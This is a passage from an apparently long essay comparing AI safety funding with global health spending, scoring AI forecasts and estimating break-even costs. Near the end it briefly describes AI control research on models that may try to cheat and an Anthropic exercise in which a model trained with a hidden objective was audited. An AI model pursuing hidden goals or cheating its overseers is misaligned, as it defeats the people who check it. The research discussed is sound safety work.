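### Which objections outlast the progress of AI

Fodor's argument has dated the most. His evidence concerned the models of early 2025, and by late 2026 his examples of what models could not do no longer applied to the best ones, though tests still need to be checked against real work. Erdil's argument and that of Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions about revenue and adoption, so only revenue and adoption figures can refute them, however much progress is made in the laboratory.

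titotal's findings don't depend on progress at all. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the choice of 10% will still have been arbitrary. The same goes for Bouchard's complaints about selective trust, copying and the lack of any test for error, which would count against a careless believer who turned out to be right. But they count only against the reasoning. Someone else could have reached the same decision by a better route, and defenders say that such a route exists.

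### A probability instead of a date

Defenders of AI work generally reply that a meaningful probability of AGI in the coming years is enough to justify it. One defender on the forum set the threshold at a 10% chance within the decade, and thought this enough to justify everything EA was then spending on AI. Others answered that the decision also depends on what else the money could do, and on whether the work makes AI safer or accidentally makes things worse.

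The reply makes the exact year unimportant, but people still have to estimate how likely the danger is. Other things being equal, work on a danger with a 10% chance of arising is worth a hundred times as much as the same work on a danger with a 0.1% chance. The defenders' argument loses almost all its force if Bouchard's estimate is right, but rather little if Erdil's is.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded the donors' organisation Giving What We Can with MacAskill in 2009, develops the argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks it is a mistake to pick a side between short and long timelines, because well-informed people disagree and no one has good grounds for thinking that all the others are wrong. Individual forecasts also cover a much wider range of dates than their headlines suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the single most likely year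 for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord argues that a government can't use the uncertainty as an excuse to assume whichever date it likes, any more than a mayor can ignore a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. Nor can it wait until the experts agree, since transformative AI may have arrived by then. He therefore wants the wider world to do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging against an early date and are betting on one. He thinks there is about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book or a new research field that takes five years to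 have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. He also warns that people who name a year will lose their credibility if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, and may have little influence later, when it matters.

His essay is about dividing effort within AI work, but the reasoning also applies to moving effort out of global health. If an organisation closes a health programme that would take five years to rebuild, on Ord's figures there is a four-in-five chance that the world will not have been transformed within those five years, and the programme will probably still be needed. Delaying safety research is also hard to undo, because research that arrives after the AI it was meant for is useless. A planner who takes both risks seriously will move resources that can be moved back, such as uncommitted grants and new hires, and will be slower to give up a research team, an audience or a reputation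 that took a decade to build.

By this standard, Open Philanthropy's 2023 cut was easier to reverse than 80,000 Hours' change of focus. The funder restored its support within three years, though too late for some people, whereas a careers service that loses its reputation for broad advice may not regain it. Ord asks funders and advisers to look at the whole portfolio of work, and in a varied portfolio one organisation can reasonably specialise in AI. Specialising becomes dangerous when many organisations do it at once because they have all read the same forecast.

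## How the forecasts have fared

AI has advanced faster than nearly everyone expected, including the people whose forecasts helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety. Critics of the shift to AI often say that AI forecasters have a poor record, usually meaning that they keep predicting breakthroughs that don't arrive. Forecasters have made large errors since 2016, but most of the errors that can be scored so far came from underestimating progress.

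### One rule for enthusiasts and sceptics

To score a forecast, a judge needs to know the event, the date and the probability. A common method, the Brier score, counts the event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the forecast probability and squares the result. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1.

| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
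|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

A sceptic who gives a 1% chance to an event that happens scores much worse than an enthusiast who gives a 60% chance to one that doesn't.

If someone said in 2025 that AGI was as likely as not by 2030, nobody can mark that forecast wrong in 2026. Until a forecast's date arrives, judges have to rely on the smaller predictions that forecasters made along the way, about test scores or company revenue. Counting results halfway through will overstate the share of forecasts that were too slow, because an event that happens early settles a forecast at once, while one that is running late leaves it open until the deadline.

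### Predictions from before the boom

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Critics are right to bring up such failed predictions. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

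Before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, its researcher Luke Muehlhauser reviewed past AI forecasts. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, concluded that researchers had been far too optimistic in at least one early period but fairly cautious since the 1970s. He also admitted there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the early forecasts.

Researchers have done better at predicting specific, nearer advances. In 2016 a survey asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after ChatGPT appeared and judged them "just right" overall. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on standard tests and overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of research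 papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### The forecast behind Open Philanthropy's priority

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. His examples of transformative AI included systems that could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016, unaided and for about the same cost as human workers. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support the 10% figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Coefficient Giving's companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, cites the forecast in its case for working on AI risk. Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast, the organisation would probably still have worked on AI but would have given it a lower priority.

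Karnofsky put little weight on surveys because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others drew up a list of the main unsolved problems in AI and found none that clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky acknowledged that three friends were not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, so his advisers did know where the field was going, but he took a real risk in trusting such a small group.

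Open Philanthropy later confirmed that the forecast runs until 2036, and AI doesn't yet meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. If 2036 passes without it, a forecast of 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01, which is nearly perfect (0 is best). Critics may fairly complain that a forecast of "at least 10%" can hardly fail. But it can still score worse than a rival forecast, and the 1% a sceptic might have given in 2016 now looks less plausible, since even the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%.

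### Cotra's estimate from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. It has three steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Cotra made several guesses based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, and took a weighted average.
2. Estimate how fast "effective" computation is growing, as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and better algorithms do more with each chip.
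3. Find the year in which the second quantity reaches the first.

Cotra's median forecast fell in the 2050s. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, explains the error. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI put the rate at 10.7-fold, which cuts the time for a billionfold increase from 16 years to less than nine. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Almost all of the error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. She had based that assumption mainly on one paper about image recognition, then adjusted it downwards, and she said openly that she had researched this part the least.

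Two years later she moved her median to 2040. Readers discussing *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* add that she gave a 35% chance by 2036. One of them asked whether she still assumed that algorithms took two and a half years to double in efficiency, since others were now saying one year. That was the right question to ask, because when the forecaster John Crox put Epoch's figures into a 2023 version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

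Nobody can check Cotra's date until AGI arrives or the 2050s pass, but her growth rate was clearly too low. Her forecast was Open Philanthropy's best known, and it put transformative AI three decades away when the organization was building up its AI grants in 2020 and 2021. Critics are therefore wrong to say that exaggerated short timelines drove those grants.

### How the superforecasters did

The superforecasters who predicted AGI in 2081 were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Forecasters and subject experts made predictions and then tried to change one another's minds. When researchers put the superforecasters' views on chips, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, it gave only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters expected transformative AI later than Cotra did, and her own forecast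 was already too slow.

The institute later scored the tournament's four AI questions whose outcomes were known. Three concerned scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth concerned a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. On average, the superforecasters had given about a 10% chance to what happened, and the subject experts about 25%. The superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84.

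The superforecasters have done worse than the specialists on the four AI questions settled so far. A critic who cites the superforecasters' date of 2081 as the sober view should mention this record, though four questions on similar subjects are a small sample.

### *AI 2027* at three-quarters speed

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check than most forecasts because it contains many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means that reality kept pace and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Their overall result was about 0.65, so a year of the scenario was taking about 18 months. They got 0.75 when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, but they thought that method was worse. The table gives some of the results, with a later revenue figure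 from the writer Benjamin Todd.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

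In July 2026 they added a note raising the overall figure to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method.

The authors graded their own forecasts, and the average hides one bad result. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's "uplift", or how much it speeds up AI research, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The scenario depends on uplift more than on anything else, because its AI becomes superhuman by speeding up its own development. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025 was too high. One of the scenario's authors replied to the critic that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is true, but revenue measures what customers will pay, so it is a poor substitute for measuring how much AI speeds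 up research.

Other forecasters did about as well for the single year 2025, with modest errors in both directions. In a survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model got 41%. Forecasters were too high on the software test (88% against an actual 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned.

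### A date that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project never held that 2027 was certain. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published. The project has since tracked estimates of when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.

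| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The superhuman coder milestone was somewhat harder to reach than the automated coder. The superhuman AI researcher is harder still, because a company that had it would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The last row is more striking because it moves to a harder milestone.

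The forecast dates moved later in December 2025 because the AI Futures Project assumed less help from AI before full automation in its new forecasting model. In April the dates moved earlier, partly because of data and partly because of judgement. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the length of task AI can manage was doubling every four to four and a half months, down from their earlier estimate of five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the length of task an automated coder must handle, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new Anthropic model impressed him.

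The November revision followed a report by METR, whose researchers had spent months studying how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researchers estimated Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI's help had previously lagged behind the scenario, but this estimate put it five months ahead. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down.

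In August, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. If METR is right, the best-known enthusiasts for short timelines were themselves badly surprised by fast progress. Lifland's median has also moved by more than four years within a year. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but no funder could sensibly have followed each revision.

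Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's finding implies. She now works at METR but had no part in the report. AI improves through larger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. To double overall progress, they would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast. They also need computing power for experiments, which she assumes is not growing any faster. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated their own speed-up at 12 times.

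Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, initially accepted this reasoning but came to doubt it. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the typical answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. He estimates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with the latest AI. He suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which Cotra's calculation leaves out. Even if AI takes over AI research, it may still lack the data to master other kinds of work.

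Tadepalli's objections seem strong enough to make 2027 only a possibility. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter and is very worried about AI, also puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year.

### Todd's scorecard and the company heads

The broadest recent comparison of forecasts with outcomes is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd has an interest in the result, because he co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He scores his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and finds that he too expected slower progress than occurred.

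Many of his figures come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned regularly since 2025. Todd joined it in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most of the panel expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

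The institute's own reports on the panel's 2026 surveys support the same conclusion. Early scoring does bias Todd's tally, because several of his examples are forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI has already beaten, while forecasts that AI will fail to meet can't be counted yet. One of those may be his own prediction that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year, which he now thinks could be too high. But early scoring can't explain errors as large as those in the forecasts on mathematics and programming.

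The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the seven, on the equations for fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, which he now calls "woefully off".

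Todd finds that the heads of AI companies were the only group who were mostly too optimistic, and only by a little. Someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. But this understates how wrong some of them were. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. That had not happened by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, this was not true across the software industry.

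If Musk's "probably" meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, much better than the superforecasters' 0.95 on the Olympiad (lower is better). One question each proves little, and someone who says "probably" every year will get a poor score every year until he is right. But critics who cite Musk's miss as proof that AI forecasts are worthless should also cite the superforecasters' miss.

A larger test is coming soon. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by someone who works on AI safety, gave this about a 6% chance.

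### A critic who changed his mind

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, went to an effective altruism conference. He had written about people who took well-paid jobs so they could give to global health charities, and he associated the movement with buying bed nets and campaigning for hens. Most of the people he met there wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that he feared a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for the world's poorest people. He was one of the first critics to make this argument, and one of the more sympathetic to the movement.

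Eleven years later, Matthews wrote that he had obviously been wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for the shock. Since they weren't, he concluded that a small group of enthusiasts must be mistaken. He now thinks the scientists and insurers were bad at prediction or had little reason to try. He also admits he was biased against anything that sounded like futurism. Among the people he met in 2015 was Chris Olah, Karnofsky's adviser, whose bet on AI has turned out far better than Matthews imagined.

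Matthews wrote the retraction as an employee of Coefficient Giving, which had by then become a very large funder of AI safety, and he thanked colleagues for comments on a draft. These ties may have biased him, but the facts he relies on are public. He concedes only that he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously. He doesn't say that the people he met were right about how dangerous AI is or how to divide money between causes.

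Matthews goes further and concludes that this community deserves much more trust. Its record partly supports him. He notes that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, predicted the events of 2025 very accurately at the end of 2024, except that they underestimated revenue. But anyone who looks back for a group that was right will find one, and Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier circle of futurists whose predictions went badly wrong. He remains very sceptical of forecasts that the economy will soon grow by 30% a year.

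Another long-standing sceptic replied that they, too, had been wrong about AI's progress and had once found Cotra's forecast absurdly early, but they still doubted that AI safety work had changed anything. Accurate forecasts of AI's progress don't show that safety work has had any effect.

### Capability, the economy and catastrophe

Critics are half right that forecasts of what AI can do have a poor record. The forecasts were often far off, and critics can fairly say that nobody should plan around a particular year. But a funder who had corrected for the past decade's errors would have moved money to AI sooner. Future forecasts may be harder to score, because fewer tests are still hard enough for AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to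 measure.

Forecasts of economic effect have done better, mainly because most forecasters expected little so soon. Todd and most of the panel predicted no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The panel typically expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Almost everyone underestimated the AI companies' revenue, though. By late 2026 AI can solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades and does a good deal of the research at the companies that build it, yet its effect on the wider economy is still small. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption would lag far behind invention, but it does not show that AI's abilities are exaggerated, or that the lag will last as long as it did for electric motors.

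Forecasts of catastrophe have no track record yet. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. Both forecasts have more than 70 years to run. The superforecasters' errors in predicting AI's performance on mathematics tests are a reason to trust them less about when powerful AI will arrive, but they are not direct evidence of what it will do.

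The past ten years of AI progress have given donors good reason to think that very capable AI is more likely to arrive, but they still have only arguments about whether it would cause a disaster. Suppose a donor thought in 2022 that such AI had a 30% chance of arriving by some date, and now thinks the chance is 60%. If they put the chance that it then causes a disaster at 10%, the danger has risen from 3% to 6%. If they put it at 0.1%, the danger has risen from 0.03% to 0.06%, and they may reasonably keep buying bed nets.

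## What AI risk spending must achieve to compare

Someone who defends AI spending by pointing to a high risk of catastrophe, such as 6%, still has to show that the spending reduces the risk. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* describes a similar case. God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to hell, and a stranger promises to save them all in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you keep your wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

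### The break-even sum

Suppose that $100 million spent on global health saves 20,000 lives, at an assumed $5,000 each (GiveWell's estimates run from about $4,000 for its best programmes to nearly $12,000 near its funding bar). Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. Spending $100 million on AI risk then saves as many lives, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by

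20,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000025, or 2.5 in a million.

This calculation counts only people alive today, so a donor can use it without being a longtermist. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* runs it in the other direction, starting from a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk, which the post calls a microdoom. That cut saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, and GiveWell's charities would need about $40 million to save as many. Grantmakers more often quote the price of a basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point, for which the break-even price is $4 billion.

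Whether a reduction of 2.5 in a million is a demanding target depends on how likely catastrophe is. For a donor who thinks the chance is 6%, $100 million must remove one part in 24,000 of the danger, compared with one part in 240 for a donor who thinks the chance is 0.06%. By the same standard, the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026 has to lower the chance by 25 in a million.

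If AI accounted for a quarter of the 2023 cut, and that quarter would have saved about 16,000 to 27,000 lives, the AI work had to lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 to 3.4 in a million to save as many.

### How much the timeline matters

Some spending helps only if dangerous AI arrives within a certain period. Research on the models of 2026, for example, may be useless against AI built on different principles in 2060. If p is the probability that dangerous AI arrives while the work is still useful, the spending must cut the risk in that case by 2.5 in a million divided by p, because it achieves nothing otherwise.

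| Chance that dangerous AI arrives in the period (p) | Cut in the risk needed if it does |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 in a million |
| 50% | 5 in a million |
| 5% | 50 in a million |
| 0.1% | 2,500 in a million, or 0.25 percentage points |

Two people who put p at 50% and 5% disagree deeply about timelines, but their thresholds differ only tenfold, while published estimates of what AI safety spending achieves differ by a factor of several hundred. A shorter timeline doesn't always raise p, because a research project that takes five years is wasted if the AI arrives in two.

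The calculation also has to account for years of life. A child who escapes malaria may gain 60 years, but most people alive today have fewer left. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* subtracts the average age of the world's population, 38, from a life expectancy of 70.5, which leaves 32.5 years each. On that basis, $100 million has to lower the risk by about 4.6 in a million. This threshold is slightly too high, since people who have reached 38 can expect to live past 70. If they have 40 years left, as Bostrom assumed, the threshold is 3.75 in a million. It rises to about 5 in a million if the catastrophe is ten years away and they would lose only 30 years each. These corrections are all small compared with the uncertainty about what the money achieves.

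### Estimates of what the money achieves

Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone had compared AI safety charities in this way. Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about where to donate, answered that nobody could do so with anything like GiveWell's rigour. People have built rough models, though.

NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, published one that he had written some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive. It treats the whole field of AI safety as a single project and divides its cost by the risk it has removed:

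cost per basis point = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked) ÷ basis points removed.

He assumed that 300 to 10,000 people, at $70,000 to $150,000 each per year for three to seven years, had lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Each basis point of risk reduction then costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million, which is about 150 times better than break-even.

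The result depends mostly on the last assumption, which covers a 200-fold range and rests on his own judgement. He thought the reduction was "not completely insignificant" but clearly below 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable upper bound. Using the most pessimistic figure at every step gives $10.5 billion per basis point, which is worse than bed nets. SoGive suspected that the field had removed more risk than he allowed, but also that each person cost more.

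The table compares his model with two other figures from his review. One is what an EA Forum respondent was willing to pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. The other comes from the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model, in which a project costing $8 billion to $20 billion lowers existential risk by 0.6 percentage points. NunoSempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but dividing the cost by 60 basis points gives about 80 times as much.

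| Source of the estimate | Cost of one basis point | Lives saved per dollar, compared with health spending at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's model of the whole field | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 3 to 2,200 times as many |
| Forum respondent's gut feeling | $100 million to $1 billion | 4 to 40 times as many |
| Rethink Priorities' default settings | $130 million to $330 million | 12 to 30 times as many |

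All three estimates put AI risk work ahead of global health, but none of them is a measurement. The models in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* show how an assumption can determine the result. The simplest assumes that expanding the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points. Dividing that reduction by the 9,650 new people gives about ten microdooms averted per person. Nobody knows whether the field could lower the risk by that much, and the paper calls its models "extremely naive".

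In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year student choosing a career, estimated the value of one more AI safety researcher, using assumptions meant to be as sceptical as possible. Hazem multiplied the chance of an AI catastrophe by the share of the risk that the researcher would remove, the chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, and the number of people at stake. By this estimate, a junior researcher is worth as much as $5.1 million a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. Hazem assumed a 0.75% chance of catastrophe, and that each doubling of all the research ever done removes 5% of the risk. Hazem says the 5% figure has no empirical basis. Hazem also mistakenly attributed the 0.75% figure to a group of forecasters who had actually said 25%, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

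The $5.1 million isn't comparable with the break-even sum, because Hazem counted about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. Counting only the 8 billion alive today reduces it to roughly $450,000 a year, a few times what NunoSempere assumed a researcher costs. If we also use Hazem's most pessimistic estimate of what research achieves, it falls to about $90,000, and the researcher does about as much good as the same money spent on nets. A sufficiently sceptical donor who counts only people alive today can therefore reasonably prefer global health.

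### Why a donor should shrink the estimates

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011, while still at GiveWell, that donors shouldn't take calculations like these literally. He said a very high estimate based on guesses is more likely to come from a bad guess than from an exceptionally good charity, so donors should combine it with their existing beliefs about how much good charities do. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* quotes him at length.

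For example, a donor might start by thinking that an AI grant does about as much good as bed nets, give or take a factor of ten. They then see a model in which the grant does 100 times as much good, but the model could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, the model is twice as uncertain as the donor's starting view. The standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the model gets a fifth of the weight, and the donor's middle estimate becomes that the grant does 100^(1/5), or about 2.5, times as much good as nets. A donor who started with an estimate of a hundredth as much good as nets, with the same uncertainty, would end up at about a sixteenth.

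This adjustment removes most of the apparent advantage of AI work without showing that bed nets are better. It also makes the choice depend on the donor's starting view, which is what critics and defenders disagree about. Health estimates need the same adjustment, but they shrink much less because trials support them.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight on future generations. But he values lives as rich countries do when they decide how much to spend on safety. Someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death values their life at $10 million, or 2,000 times the $5,000 it takes to save a life through global health. A programme could therefore be an excellent use of American taxes and still save far fewer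 lives than the same money spent on bed nets. One reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper, raised a related objection, thinking that the summary left out how much risk reduction each dollar buys.

Commenters on the announcement by 80,000 Hours argued over the same question without a model. One thought that GiveWell's charities probably beat work on existential risk for anyone who isn't a longtermist. Another guessed that a campaign to pause AI might buy humanity a year for a few billion dollars. Spread over 8 billion people, that comes to about $1 per year of healthy life, compared with the $100 Coefficient Giving will now pay in global health. This assumes that the campaign would succeed and that everyone would otherwise be dead.

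### Can anyone tell whether the work helps?

To match $100 million of malaria nets, spending on AI risk has to make safe AI slightly more likely, which it could do without a complete solution. Davis's complaint in Jacobin that nobody has a technical plan for safe AI therefore doesn't show that the money achieves nothing. Nets save lives in the DRC even though no one has a robust plan for eradicating malaria there.

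The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Net distributors can learn from trials which nets work and change what they buy, but nobody can run a trial on existential risk. The best substitute NunoSempere can suggest is to study intermediate results, for instance by comparing the later careers of people a training programme barely accepted with those of people it barely rejected. Even a perfect study would show only whether the programme produces researchers, and somebody would still have to guess their value.

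The field also changes faster than anyone can study it. Claire Zabel, who worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety at Open Philanthropy, told Trazzi that one of the studies behind GiveWell's recommendations took about eight years, while a line of AI safety research can come into fashion and go out again within a few. Austin, who works at the funding platform Manifund, added that AI safety is a small field in which people know one another, so it takes a thick skin to publish criticism of a colleague's charity. Longview Philanthropy offers private advice, including cost-effectiveness estimates, to donors who give more than $100,000 a year, but outsiders can't check it.

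The sceptic who replied to Matthews's retraction couldn't name a breakthrough from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute after 25 years or from Redwood Research after five. Defenders cited Redwood's work on AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to cheat. They also listed government AI security institutes, independent testers such as METR, and training programmes that had brought talented people into the field. Another reader pointed out that the sceptic already doubted the usefulness of most of these. A defender replied that AI had not yet been able to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. The reply is reasonable, but it means donors still have no direct evidence that the work averts disasters.

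The best concrete result in that discussion comes from an exercise Anthropic ran in 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Defenders counted this as a success for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because teams that had an interpretability tool used it. The sceptic compared the exercise to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, which doesn't show that a treatment will work in patients.

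The sceptic's comparison seems fair. The researchers had planted the objective themselves, and one of the successful teams found it by searching the training data without the tool. Still, nobody could have run such a test ten years earlier, and it produced the practical finding that outside inspectors need more access than an ordinary user has. Safety researchers also have to keep up with AI. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by late 2026, methods that work on small planted faults have less time to mature before someone needs them.

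### Work that companies would do anyway

The sceptic also suspected that AI companies would have done much of this research without charitable funding, since customers don't want a product that nobody understands. One defender compared how often other researchers cite each company's recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were cited more than OpenAI, and all three were cited far more than the rest. This order roughly matched an independent rating of how seriously the companies take safety. If customers were driving the research, the differences between companies should be smaller.

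That suggests the beliefs of a company's staff matter, but it doesn't show that donations do. The companies at the top of the list can pay for their own research. A donor's money probably adds more where nobody can sell the result, such as independent testing or theoretical work. *When is AI safety research harmful* similarly distinguishes highly theoretical research, which probably wouldn't happen otherwise, from experimental research on current models, which displaces more of what companies would do themselves. Donated money may also bring a result forward, but the value of that depends heavily on timelines. Getting a result two years early is worth a great deal if AGI arrives in those two years and little if AGI is decades away.

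### Research that speeds up AI

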